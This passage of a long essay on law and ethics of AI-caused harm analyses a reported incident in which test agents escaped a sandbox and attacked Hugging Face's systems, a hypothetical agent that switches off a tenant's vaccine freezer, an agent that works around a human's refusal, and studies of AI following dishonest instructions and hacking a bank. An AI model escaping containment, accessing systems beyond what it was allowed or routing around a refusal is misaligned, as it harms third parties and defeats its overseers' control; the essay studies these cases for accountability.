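The other precedent that Cohen and colleagues cite is *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil claim by a car owner over a remote software update that had damaged a system in his car. A federal court in Georgia held that he had adequately alleged the necessary intent, although the damage was unintended. The court was deciding whether the claim could go ahead, and did not find that Porsche had broken the law. For a prosecutor, the case also has the same limitation as *Morris*, because a carmaker that sends an update to a car means to reach that car's system, whereas nobody at OpenAI sent anything to Hugging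 Face's servers.

### Could recklessness in running the test be enough?

Cohen and colleagues still see a plausible case under the reckless damage offence. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it told a very capable model to exploit security flaws, disabled its safeguards and left it an indirect link to the outside world. The warnings in May, June and early July support this argument, because staff had seen agents escape and the company carried on testing.

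This argument may well prove recklessness, but the offence also requires that a person "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". Running even an extremely risky test does not meet that requirement if nobody meant the agents to enter an outside computer, so the prosecutor would have to find the intention elsewhere.

Even if OpenAI intended its agents to break into its own test machines, that was not an unlawful intention that the law could transfer to other computers. English and American criminal law sometimes transfer an intention from one victim to another, so a person who shoots at one man and kills another is still a murderer, but that shooter meant to commit a crime from the start.

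The published facts do not support another argument the prosecutor might make, that a break-in was so certain that OpenAI must have intended it. A team knew that some agents had reached the internet, and others knew that agents had taken over an internal service. Knowing this is not the same as being practically certain that the agents would attack another company, especially after staff had fixed the flaws they knew about.

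OpenAI reports that a team had seen agents using the message board in May, but that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not grasp its significance in early July. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what a bank's employees knew when deciding what the bank knew. But a court cannot as easily combine several people's innocent intentions into a guilty one.

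A court could instead attribute the agents' apparent purpose to OpenAI. Gervais and Nay's proposal would allow something like this, and so would Ayres and Balkin's presumption that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. These proposals suit a claim for damages better than a criminal trial. American judges usually resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court read this statute narrowly, partly because a broad reading would have made millions of ordinary computer users criminals.

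So recklessness alone is probably not enough under the American Act, but this is uncertain because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system makes the intrusion. Prosecutors also have a reason to test the question, since an executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". They would still have to prove the same elements of the offence, which an executive order cannot change.

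Anthropic would have a stronger defence than OpenAI, even on recklessness. If its staff believed that the test environments had no internet connection, they did not consciously take the risk that a model would use one, though they may have been negligent in not checking. OpenAI's staff knew that their environment had a link to the outside and that agents had already abused it.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including who approved it and what containment they relied on, because a documented risk analysis can help rebut an accusation of recklessness. But the analysis can also support that accusation, because listing "the agents may attack outside systems" as a risk proves that the company knew of the danger, which is one of the two elements of recklessness. The record protects the company only if the precautions listed in it were reasonable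 and the staff took them.

Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in this position to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences. Foreseeability matters a great deal for civil liability but less under these two statutes, because a company that repeats the test next year, knowing what happened with Hugging Face, may be more reckless than OpenAI was and still not intend its agent to enter anyone's computer.

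### An innocent agent needs a guilty human

None of this protects a person who wants an agent to commit a crime. Under English law, someone who commits a crime through an "innocent agent", such as a child or a deceived adult, has long been treated as committing it themselves. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby did not need it and put the bottle on a mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although the poison reached the baby in a way she had not planned.

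An engineer who told an agent to steal files from Hugging Face would be in a similar position, even if the agent chose the method or acted while the engineer was asleep. A court might not need the doctrine, since it could treat the agent as a tool.

The doctrine can attribute an act only to a person who already has a guilty mind. The Law Commission gives the example of an AI system that sends false statements to investors. Suppose a company tells an agent to interest investors in its new shares, and the agent invents a £10 million contract. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person who makes a false representation commits fraud only if they act dishonestly, know that it is or might be untrue, and intend to make a gain or cause a loss. A director who told the agent to lie could be guilty. But if the director honestly expected accurate letters and never saw the false ones, no human was dishonest,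 so no one can be convicted of the fraud.

The Financial Services Act 2012 contains a narrower offence of making misleading statements about investments, for which recklessness can be enough. A director who had already caught the agent inventing figures and let it keep writing without checks would be at more risk under that Act. How well autonomy works as a defence therefore depends on the state of mind each crime requires.

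The ignorance that prevents a fraud conviction is a much worse defence when the investor sues. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a company whose false statement induces somebody to contract with it must normally pay damages unless it proves that it reasonably believed the statement was true. If a court treated the agent's letter as the company's own statement, as the Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot, the company would be unable to prove this because nobody there had heard of the £10 million contract.

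### Crimes that do not require intention

Legislators have sometimes written offences that avoid the problem. In *Environment Agency v Empress Car Co* (1998), a company kept a diesel tank, whose tap had no lock, in a yard that drained into a river. An unknown person opened the tap, and the diesel ran into the river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution, an offence that required neither intention nor negligence. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that vandalism was an ordinary fact of life, and that only something extraordinary would have meant that the company had not caused the pollution.

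A similar offence for AI might punish any company whose agents enter somebody else's computer, unless the event was extraordinary. OpenAI would find it hard to defend itself against such a charge after the warnings it had received. But courts have treated the reasoning in *Empress* as specific to that kind of offence, and Lord Bingham refused to apply it to manslaughter in *Kennedy*. An offence that requires no fault would also apply to a company that had taken every sensible precaution. A crime of *recklessly* letting an agent break into computers, which is close to what Mishcon de Reya has in mind, would be fairer and would cover conduct that the current statutes miss.

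Under English law, a person can already be guilty of manslaughter through gross negligence without intending any harm. A company can be guilty of corporate manslaughter if the way its senior managers organised its activities was a substantial part of a gross failure of care that caused a death. If an agent had broken into a hospital's systems and a patient had died, prosecutors might have been able to bring one of these charges even though nobody ordered the break-in.

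### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal civil investigation in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand by other states that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe.

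On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them with too little supervision, in an environment with flaws the models could exploit. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

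His claims rest on two areas of California law. The state's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A practice can count as fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so he does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive the public or to attack Hugging Face.

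His other claim is for public nuisance, which covers activities that unreasonably interfere with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. He argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The nuisance claim seems the less certain of the two. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes, but it required proof that they had known of the danger. The evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger looks fairly strong, since it had seen its own agents get out. It may be harder to show that the tests interfered with a considerable number of people, because the main attack damaged one company. Bonta answers that any computer connected to the internet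 is at risk.

Courts elsewhere have also resisted extending public nuisance. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it did not think nuisance law should cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's tests are closer to a traditional nuisance, because the company was carrying on a dangerous activity on what were in effect its own premises, and the danger escaped.

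Neither claim depends on treating the agents as criminals or employees. Bonta blames the company for decisions people made, such as leaving out safeguards while experimenting with its models. The closest civil precedent is *Dorset Yacht*, where the claim was based on the officers' failure to supervise the trainees rather than on any wish for the damage.

OpenAI could reply that it had fixed the flaws it knew about and that the agents escaped through one nobody had discovered. This supports the claim that OpenAI took reasonable care, but it is a weak argument that the escape was unforeseeable. The agents' task was to find and exploit flaws, and one of the main dangers of setting such a task is that they will find an unknown flaw in the sandbox.

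California bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", which should also make it difficult for OpenAI to blame the agents. The ban might not apply here, because it covers AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and the plaintiff in this case is the state. Even without the ban, a company accused of failing to control autonomous agents would have little reason to use this defence.

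### What the state wants and how OpenAI replied

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the risky ones. He is also seeking financial penalties (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. In cases about misleading statements, California courts have often counted the people affected instead. A million misled customers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion, though a judge could impose far less.

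A court order may matter more than the money. It could, for instance, require OpenAI to stop a test when agents get out, or to run hacking tests only on machines with no outside connection. A conviction would punish OpenAI for what happened in July but would not necessarily make the next test safer.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. If true, this makes the case harder for outsiders to judge, since most of the known timeline comes from OpenAI's own report.

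OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that the company would keep working with the attorney general.

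Anthropic's disclosure supports the claim that the problem is not OpenAI's alone, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios. If every laboratory knew that agents might behave this way, OpenAI will also find it harder to call the attack unforeseeable.

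The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations had already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies on 12 November, also under the unfair competition law. They want an injunction and argue that none of the companies can reliably control its systems. Their claim is much more ambitious than California's because they must persuade a judge that developing these models at all is an unfair or unlawful practice under present conditions, whereas Bonta can concentrate on what one company did after particular warnings.

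### What Hugging Face could claim for itself

A lawsuit by the state does not necessarily compensate the company that the agents attacked. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might sue under section 1030(g) of the American computer crime statute, which allows anyone who suffers loss from a violation to claim damages. But the claimant must still prove a violation, and so has the same difficulty as a prosecutor in showing that the access was intentional, though the standard of proof is lower. The section also expressly excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software.

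Ordinary negligence is a more natural claim, since it requires no intention. Hugging Face would say that OpenAI failed to contain agents it knew to be dangerous. The obstacle is that Hugging Face's loss may count as purely financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles lost income after a huge gas leak, and California's highest court refused to let them recover in negligence because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. OpenAI could argue that the same rule covers the cost of investigating an intrusion and replacing passwords. Hugging Face would answer that the agents had interfered directly with its machines and data, whereas those businesses had only lost income. If that answer failed, Hugging Face might have to bear its own costs even if OpenAI had been careless and could not use the agents' autonomy as a defence.

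## Is anyone to blame when nobody could control or predict the agent?

Blame depends more directly than liability on what people knew and could have done, so whether Hugging Face can recover its costs does not settle whether OpenAI's staff behaved well. For the same reason, "nobody could have known it would do that" might fail as a defence in court but still be a good answer to an angry tenant.

### Control, knowledge and learning machines

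Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, turned that plea into a general argument:

1. We can justly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of some learning machines can neither predict nor sufficiently control what the machines do.
3. So there are some things these machines do for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

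The first step fits many ordinary judgments about blame. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We would not blame the technician, who could not see the hole or react in time.

For the second step, Matthias begins with machines that do not learn. The owner can find out from the instruction manual what such a machine will do, and so can control it. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes with experience. Suppose the Mars vehicle steers itself using what it has learned from its own pictures of the ground, and falls into a hole. The operator did not send it there, and the programmer chose a sensible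 method and wrote the code correctly.

Matthias adds that a machine learning by trial and error must sometimes make errors, so its maker has to allow them. He thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines and will have to deal with the responsibility gap both morally and legally.

The freezer agent may not learn from its work in the warehouse, but the second premise could still apply to it because the energy manager cannot list its steps in advance. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out that gaps can arise without a learning machine, for example in a large bureaucracy where many people each contribute a little to a bad result.

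The argument is weakest in what it requires people to predict. Matthias considers a lift company that might know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He says this does not help establish responsibility, because it does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no mistakes. Yet we often blame people who knew only that there was a risk. A drunk driver cannot predict whether he will hit anyone, let alone whom, and that ignorance does not excuse him. If knowing the risk can be enough for blame, the conclusion may not follow even if the second premise is true. Courts face a similar choice when they decide how precisely a harm must have been foreseeable.

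### The soldiers who surrendered

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not mistaken them for a threat, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects all of them. The programmers may have warned the army about the aircraft's limits, and in any case they could not predict what it would decide after learning from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander's orders influenced the aircraft but did not determine its choice. Sparrow thinks holding the aircraft itself responsible would make sense only if we could punish it, and that punishment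 requires a capacity to suffer. He believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

Sparrow concedes, however, that if autonomy meant only that a weapon was unpredictable, using it would be like firing long-range artillery. An officer who orders the guns to fire knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow's argument therefore depends on the aircraft choosing its targets in some stronger sense, which he admits "must remain somewhat mysterious".

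The aircraft must also be independent enough to relieve the commander of responsibility, but not so independent that it becomes responsible itself. To show that this is possible, Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers, who make real decisions but are too young to answer fully for them. The comparison is good, but it also helps his opponents. We severely blame the adults who send children into battle, and recruiting children under 15 is itself a war crime. Sparrow could reply that these adults deserve blame for using children as soldiers, not for each killing. Even so, nobody would say the children's independence leaves the adults with little to answer for.

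### Blame for letting it run

Many philosophers reply to Matthias and Sparrow that somebody chose to use the machine, and that this choice was both controlled and informed. In one version of the reply, a commander controls whether the weapon kills if she could have kept it on the ground and it would then have killed nobody. This definition of control is too broad by itself. It is close to the "but for" test, which the engineer who fuelled the aircraft might also pass, so the commander and the engineer have to be distinguished by what they knew.

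Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think we can blame a commander who consciously sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians, or a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. On this view, unpredictability can be a reason for blame instead of an excuse. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, similarly locates the ethical problem in weapons that are not predictable enough, not in machines' inability to bear responsibility. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that even self-learning weapons may be acceptable under restricted conditions. If so, an officer's blame should depend partly on where and how she used the weapon.

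The reply works well for some warehouse managers and badly for others. A manager who saw the agent switch off a kitchen fridge during a trial and then gave it control of the tenants' circuits is clearly to blame for what happened to the vaccines. A second manager never asked what the circuits supplied. He didn't know about the freezer, but he could have found out with one phone call, so his ignorance is no excuse.

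A third manager is in charge of the thoroughly tested agent that ignored the "Cold store" label, and he did everything anyone could reasonably ask. His choice to use the agent was controlled and informed, but it was also a good choice, so tracing the harm back to it gives us no one to blame. If there is a responsibility gap, it is in cases like this one, which are much rarer than Matthias's argument suggests.

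The reply also implies, awkwardly, that the loss adds nothing to the first manager's blame if he deserves blame only for taking the risk. Cardi's two drunk drivers were likewise equally negligent whatever they hit. Some people accept that, but others feel that the spoiled vaccines must make some moral difference. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck.

### Is anything missing?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no responsibility gap, even in the third manager's case. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning: if we can trace the harm to a human, we can hold that human responsible in the usual way, and if we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, it is a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible. Tigard also suggests, more controversially,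 that some kinds of responsibility may apply to some machines.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reach a similar conclusion by comparing the problem to engineering. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions, and we accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some such cases are acceptable, but object that engineers know roughly what reasonable care involves for a bridge, while people still disagree about what it involves for AI. They also don't want engineers to settle that question alone.

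Tigard is right that misfortune without a culprit is nothing new, but a company that replaces its technicians with an agent makes it more common. If a technician had ignored the label, the tenant could have demanded an explanation and perhaps received an apology. The company has removed the person who would have owed these, so a responsibility gap can be a loss even when nobody is guilty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can legitimately escape blame will have less reason to be careful, and that victims may have nobody to direct their anger at.

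Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace part of the disagreement to an older dispute about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to feelings such as resentment. In the case of the label, one philosopher may treat the tenant's resentment as a sign that something has gone morally wrong, while another may treat it as a natural feeling with no proper target, like anger at the weather.

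Unlike Matthias, Kiener (2025) thinks AI harm leaves us with an abundance of responsible people. Kim's list of the human decisions behind the freezer's loss supplies several candidates, but that does not mean each deserves much blame. Small, understandable mistakes by ten people may add up to a disaster without anyone having behaved very badly.

### Four gaps and their remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has gone wrong by treating one word as if it named one thing. They distinguish four gaps:

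| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | A self-driving car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain their own decision | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | An official who can justify a decision to the public | A government relies on a private firm's software to help make its decisions |
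| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job, and can do it | Engineers or managers think only about the technical benefits of AI |

Matthias and Sparrow mainly discuss the first gap, and filling one gap can leave the others open. If an insurance fund paid the vaccine tenant $400,000, the tenant might still have no explanation, and the company might have no more reason than before to watch its agent. Better explanations from the software would not be enough either. Even if experts worked out months later why the agent ignored the label, it might still be true that nobody could have prevented it.

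The remedy they favour is "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the people, organisation and software together to respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned. An agent that saves $30 of electricity by spoiling a tenant's vaccines fails this condition badly if nobody can correct the mistake. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can and cannot do, realise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and be able to fulfil that responsibility.

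Tracing is more useful than arguing about whether a gap exists, because a company can check both conditions before anything goes wrong. But it could easily become a formality. If the facilities company makes the energy manager responsible without training him or giving him the power to stop the agent, it has only chosen whom to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone", in which an operator takes the blame for a system that other people designed and controlled.

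### Could a gap be a good thing?

Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when we face tragic choices, in which every option violates some serious moral claim. For example, a doctor can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Whichever she chooses, she fails to save someone she would normally have a duty to save, and she may feel guilty for years.

People often cope with such choices by handing them to somebody else, who then suffers instead. Danaher mentions Facebook's content moderators, who look at horrifying material so that users don't have to. A machine could make a tragic choice without distress, but we would get that benefit only if we also stopped looking for a human to blame. Danaher limits the argument to reliable systems and truly tragic choices, and he accepts that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions themselves.

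The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation reduces responsibility. In an example based on his, a hospital's managers must divide money between treatments for different illnesses, and let a machine do it. They would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should make them less responsible. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who cannot agree how to divide a field and ask an arbitrator to decide. He argues that their decision to ask was sensible and is separate from the arbitrator's decision. Danaher also doubts that anybody should be blamed for the outcome of a tragic choice.

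That last reply creates a problem for Danaher's argument. If the doctor does not deserve blame for choosing between her patients, we should stop blaming her, which we can do without a machine. Danaher hopes that machines will help to break the habit of blaming. They might, but their purpose would then be to change our attitudes. He also suggests that for tragic choices an opaque system may sometimes be better than a transparent one. The family of the patient who died would probably disagree, because they could accept that nobody was to blame and still want to know how the decision was made.

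In any case, the argument does not help the facilities company. Choosing between saving electricity and preserving vaccines was not a tragic conflict, because an employee who knew about the freezer would have left it on without hesitation.

Critics also warn of "agency laundering", where people hide their part in a harmful decision by passing it through a machine. Danaher answers that organisations should openly discuss whether a choice is really tragic before delegating it, and that social insurance could compensate people harmed by it. This would help if organisations were honest with themselves about why they were delegating.

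### Cheating through a machine

Experiments suggest that many people are not. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied dishonesty and delegation in an article in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and reported it, and higher reports earned them more money. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others left the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways:

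| How people reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose an honest or dishonest player's data to train it | About half |
| Set a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

The less precisely people had to say what the machine should do, the more they cheated. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows two, report six" has to spell out the lie, while people who set a goal only had to move it towards profit. Some may not have known exactly what the machine would then report, but that uncertainty is probably part of the temptation.

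The machines also followed dishonest instructions more often than people did. In the die task, human helpers carried out fully dishonest instructions in 42% of cases, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4. In a second task, about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. A company that asks its staff to cheat can expect some of them to refuse, and giving the work to software weakens that check. The most effective safeguard was a user instruction that expressly forbade cheating in that task, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

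These results matter for Matthias's first premise because they suggest that people may prefer arrangements in which they know less. An energy manager who types "cut the bill" never has to write "even if it harms the tenants". If he chose the vague instruction to avoid thinking about the tenants, his ignorance is a poor excuse. The experiments cannot show that this was his reason. They measured small lies for money, whereas an overlooked freezer may be an honest mistake, and an average across thousands of participants cannot establish one manager's reasons. But the experiments do give his employer a good reason to insist on specific instructions.

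### Whom do people blame?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked whether other people would excuse such a manager. In five online studies, British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank and caused millions of dollars in losses. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how much it had caused the losses and how much it deserved blame.

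In the first study, 50 people read that a user, Henry Brown, had asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, they rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causing the losses, and the AI 78 and Brown 45 for blame. They also thought the AI was better able than Brown to foresee the outcome.

The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided:

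| What happened | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asked for money, AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Carro and Lagnado see an effect of autonomy here, but the design allows another explanation. Only the user in the first row is a criminal, so participants may have blamed him for wanting a crime. Between the second row and the third, the user remains innocent while the AI becomes much more autonomous and gets a goal of its own, yet the scores hardly change. Who had chosen to hack the bank mattered a great deal to these participants. The freezer case resembles the second row because the manager set the goal and the agent chose the means, although switching off a circuit is not a crime.

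The third study reversed the roles. When an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack a bank, participants rated the person's blame at about 94 and the AI's at only about 25. Brown had received twice the AI's rating for making the same request of an AI. Participants blamed the person more even when the AI expressly told the person to hack the bank. In an earlier experiment by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, one human told another to do something wrong, and people again generally saw the one who did it as the main cause. When an AI carries out the order, people seem to focus instead on the human who gave it, perhaps because they doubt that the AI could have refused.

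Other experiments had mixed results, according to Carro and Lagnado's review. Studies of self-driving cars found that people blamed the human less than the system. Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision in farming. Minjoo Joo found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and the human less. If that is right, a company might benefit from telling a jury what its agent "wanted" or "believed".

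The fourth study introduced a developer that had either ignored worrying safety tests or failed to run them. Participants thought the developer had contributed heavily to the losses. Adding the developer lowered the user's scores but barely changed the AI's, so the humans seemed to share blame with one another more than with the AI. The fifth study split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI had chosen to hack, the user's blame score fell from 50 to 28, although his actions were the same as before.

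A defence lawyer might make a client look less responsible by describing the agent as a long series of components, and naming the developer might help too. But the figure of 50 comes from the second study, which had different and on average younger participants, so the true effect may be smaller. The participants also answered alone and online, without hearing evidence, a judge's instructions or the arguments of other jurors. And they could blame the AI, which a jury dividing compensation, as in *Benavides*, normally cannot do. The studies do not show how participants would have redistributed the 74 points of blame they gave the AI if they had been able to blame only humans and companies.

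Such findings are still relevant to law, because judges and jurors often rely on common sense about causes, and Hart and Honoré built their principle on it. They are much less useful for deciding who deserves blame. Carro and Lagnado think their results run counter to the responsibility gap, since people continued to hold humans responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime. But Matthias argued that blaming someone would be unjust, not that people would stop doing it, and participants could all agree and still be unfair to Henry Brown. The fifth study gives a reason to doubt their judgments. Brown made the same request in both versions and knew no more about hacking in one than in the other, so he cannot have deserved half as much blame in one version because it described the software as two programs instead of one.

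## When does human approval keep someone responsible?

Henry Brown, the user in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, never approved the bank hack. If the AI had shown him its plan and he had clicked "yes", he could not have said he knew nothing about it. Companies can get the same effect with an approval step, which makes an AI agent wait for a human to confirm an action before taking it.

An approval step shows a person the proposed action and gives them a chance to stop it, so it strengthens the link between that person and any harm. It can also weaken the link to the developer, who could argue that the employee's "yes" was an intervening act.

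The strength of that argument depends on what the employee knew. If he read in the request that circuit C14 supplied a tenant's vaccine freezer and still clicked "yes", his act was free, deliberate and informed, and the developer has a good defence. If the request read only "Switch off C14?", he was more like the nurse who injects poison believing it is medicine. He may have been careless not to ask what C14 supplied, but a careless act is less likely than a deliberate one to break the chain.

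A similar question arises in English law about goods that somebody could have inspected. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), about a snail allegedly found in a bottle of ginger beer, the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care if its goods reach them with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". Later courts have generally asked whether the manufacturer had good reason to expect an inspection that would reveal the danger. By that standard, the developer would have to show that it had good reason to expect the employee to check the circuit, not merely that he could have checked it.

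### The doctor between the maker and the patient

American law lets manufacturers of prescription drugs and many medical devices rely on a doctor's judgment. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, they must warn the doctor about risks but need not warn the patient. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Justice Groban (2024) wrote for the California Supreme Court that the rule exists because a doctor has the training to understand the risks and can weigh them for a particular patient. If the manufacturer warns the doctor properly and the doctor does not pass the warning on, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not against the manufacturer.

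Suppose the developer warns the facilities company that the agent cannot tell a freezer from a heater, and that somebody who knows the building should check every circuit. The company never passes this warning on to the employee who approves the agent's requests. The developer is then in roughly the position of a drug maker that warned a doctor who never told the patient, and the tenant would have a better case against the company than against the developer.

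The doctrine does not protect a manufacturer that gives a poor warning. Michelle Himes received electroconvulsive therapy 26 times for severe depression. She alleged that the device caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that its maker had not warned her doctor of those risks. The maker replied that her doctor would have recommended the treatment anyway. The court held that she could still prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused, even if the doctor still recommended treatment.

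The maker's lawyer also argued that the doctor had never read its materials, and that the chain of causation breaks if a doctor would not have read a better warning. The court did not decide that point, which matters most for approval steps. The developer could similarly argue that a clearer approval request would have made no difference because the employee clicked "yes" without reading. The tenant might answer that the employee had stopped reading because the developer's software interrupted him all day.

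Courts have refused to apply the learned intermediary doctrine where no doctor exercises individual judgment. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio after receiving a vaccine in a mass immunisation programme. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense* quotes the court's conclusion that the manufacturer had to warn the consumer or adequately arrange for someone else to do so. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), where a public health nurse was involved, the court reasoned that without a physician's "individualized balancing" of the risks, the justification for the rule "evaporates", according to the same site. Approving hundreds of an AI agent's requests a day seems closer to mass immunisation than to a doctor's judgment about one patient.

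The analogy has two other weaknesses. The doctrine concerns warnings, so it would not excuse a developer for a badly designed agent. Also, nobody asked the tenant whether to switch off the freezer, whereas a patient can refuse a treatment.

### What makes an approval real

A person's approval is a good reason to hold them responsible only if they understand the action, have time to consider it, can refuse without penalty, and decide before it takes effect. The table applies these conditions to two of the freezer settings.

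| Condition | Approve: the agent waits for a "yes" | Veto: the agent acts at six unless somebody objects |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the action | Yes, if the request identifies the freezer | Only if somebody reads the message and it identifies the freezer |
| Has time | Depends on how many other requests are waiting | Depends on when the message arrives and who is at work |
| Can refuse without penalty | Doubtful if his bonus depends on the energy bill | Doubtful for the same reason |
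| Decides before it takes effect | Yes, if the agent has not already begun | Yes, if he objects before six |

To understand what they are approving, the employee needs more than the circuit's name. The agent has data showing that C14 draws a lot of electricity day and night, as a freezer would. If the request leaves this out, the employee has less information about the proposed action than the agent does.

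A refusal must also have an effect. One software practitioner interviewed for the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests from an agent, which then continued with another approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit. In the warehouse, if the employee refused to let the agent cut C14, the agent might raise the freezer's temperature setting instead, and the vaccines would still spoil.

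The last condition can fail in the approve setting too. Suppose the agent switches C14 off overnight as a trial and asks in the morning whether to make the change permanent. The vaccines are already warm, so the employee's answer makes little difference and should not make him responsible for the loss.

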